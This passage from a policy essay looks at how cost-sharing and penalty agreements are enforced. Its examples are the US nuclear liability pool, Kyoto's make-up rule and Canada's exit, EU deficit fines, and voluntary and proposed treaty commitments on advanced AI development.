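Congress has so far strengthened the system, although it could weaken it and the industry can lobby it to do so. Congress raised the maximum payment per reactor from the $5 million set in 1975 to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, with increases for inflation since then. In 2024, it extended the system through 2065.

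The regulator has never had to collect the shared payments, so this record doesn't show how well the system would work after a major accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to claims and legal costs of about $70 million, which ordinary insurance covered. After a much larger accident, owners facing bills for someone else's mistake might ask Congress for relief, and Congress might agree.

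The Act also differs from the agreement in the four-party example because it shares the cost of accidents rather than the cost of preventing them. The owner responsible for an accident pays no more into the shared fund than any other owner, so the fund does little to reward care. Care depends instead on inspections, licensing and the owner's fear of losing an expensive plant. The owners' total liability is also capped at roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for damage beyond that.

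### Kyoto's make-up rule

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country that accepted a target an allowance of emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country could exceed its allowance if it bought unused allowances from others. If its emissions still exceeded the allowances it held, it had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every excess tonne, and it lost the right to sell allowances.

The other governments could not easily waive this penalty. An enforcement branch of ten members, acting as individuals, decided whether a country had complied. Governments could override its decision only if the country appealed, claiming unfair procedure, and three quarters of those voting agreed to the override.

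The penalty was weak because it depended on a future target, which each country had to accept for itself. Suppose a country exceeds its allowance by 10 tonnes and owes a deduction of 13 tonnes from its next allowance. The deduction has no effect if the country negotiates a new target 13 tonnes looser than it would otherwise have accepted, and it can't be applied at all if the country refuses any new target.

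Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011, the government gave a year's notice that it would leave the protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch could not have ruled on Canada's total emissions until long after that, so Canada incurred no penalty.

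The withdrawal does not prove that the penalty had no effect. If the government had expected no consequences, it could have stayed and missed its target. It may have withdrawn to avoid an official finding against it or pressure to buy allowances, although domestic politics could also explain its choice.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Only nine had emitted more than their original allowances and needed extra ones. This is weak evidence about the make-up rule, because many of the targets were easy to meet. Industrial output in Russia and other former communist countries had collapsed after 1990, which left them with far more allowances than they needed, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere. Canada and the United States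 would have found compliance hard, but they are not counted because Canada left and the United States never ratified the protocol.

The enforcement branch did impose some smaller sanctions. In April 2008, it suspended Greece from trading allowances because of faults in the country's system for measuring emissions. It restored Greece's rights in November, after the government corrected the faults.

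Later climate agreements relied less on penalties. Japan and Russia declined to take targets for Kyoto's second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment establishing those targets came into force only on the period's last day. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, and the committee that reviews compliance must be "non-punitive".

### The European Union's cancelled fines

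The EU's fiscal rules are relevant because governments agreed to fines for breaking them and then had to decide whether to impose those fines on one another. However, the rules are not a safety agreement, and they do not divide a shared cost.

The European Union's fiscal rules require each government to keep its annual deficit to 3 per cent of GDP or less, with some exceptions. One reason is that excessive borrowing by one country can create a crisis for others that share the euro. In 2003, France and Germany escaped the next stage of the enforcement procedure because too few governments voted for it.

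In 2011 the EU tried to prevent this from happening again by reversing the voting rule. A fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, now takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it within ten days. The standard fine for a euro country that fails to take effective action against an excessive deficit is 0.2 per cent of GDP.

In July 2016, the EU's finance ministers decided that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action. The standard fine would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but the rules allow the Commission to recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government concerned. Both governments made such a request, and the Commission recommended fines of zero. The ministers agreed in August.

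The reversed vote made it harder for governments to block a fine, but there could be no fine unless the Commission wanted one. The other governments had little reason to insist on a fine, since the money would have gone to the euro area's rescue fund instead of directly to them, and some of them might want leniency themselves in future. There was also a reasonable argument for leniency, because a fine would have added to the deficits it was meant to discourage.

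Both countries received new deadlines and met them. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 per cent of GDP in 2016, and Spain's fell below 3 per cent in 2018. The threat of a later fine may have helped, but both economies were also recovering.

The fines may have deterred some governments, but this is hard to measure because a government that keeps its deficit low to avoid a fine looks the same as one that would have kept it low anyway. EU countries outside the euro provide a partial comparison, since they have the same deficit limit but do not face these fines. However, they also have their own currencies and often very different economies, so comparing deficits alone would not show whether the fines worked. Relying on well-known cases would understate any deterrence, because a cancelled fine attracts more attention than a breach that never happened.

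The EU fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 for false statistics, because Valencia's regional government had misreported its finances, and fined Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over debt figures from Salzburg. Kyoto's enforcement branch also acted against faulty records but never applied the make-up rule. Bad records may be easier to penalise because they are easier to prove and harder to blame on a recession, and the penalties were also small. A safety agreement could begin with modest, automatic penalties for missing or false records, especially since it needs those records to prove any other default.

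The EU seems to have drawn a similar lesson about the size of fines. A 2024 reform reduced the fine at the last stage of the deficit procedure to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, up to a total of 0.5 per cent. A smaller fine deters less if governments impose it, but they may be more willing to impose it.

### Commitments on advanced AI

Recent commitments by AI developers do not appear to share costs or penalise default. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditing, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and its reported terms include no common fund or fine. Earlier that month, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside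 the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would do the same. If one company broke its promise, the other could end its own evaluations in response, but both might prefer to cancel that threat because carrying it out would reduce oversight at both companies.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stronger enforcement, though they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their draft would ban the largest AI training runs and require inspections of large groups of AI chips. The proposed responses to violations include sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a prohibited project. Sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, so both sides may later want to lift them. Countries that fear a dangerous project have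 a stronger reason to stop it, although trying could start a wider conflict. An executive council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so if either country broke it, that country would have a seat on the body deciding how to respond. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so the agreement can adapt quickly, but this would also make penalties easier to soften.
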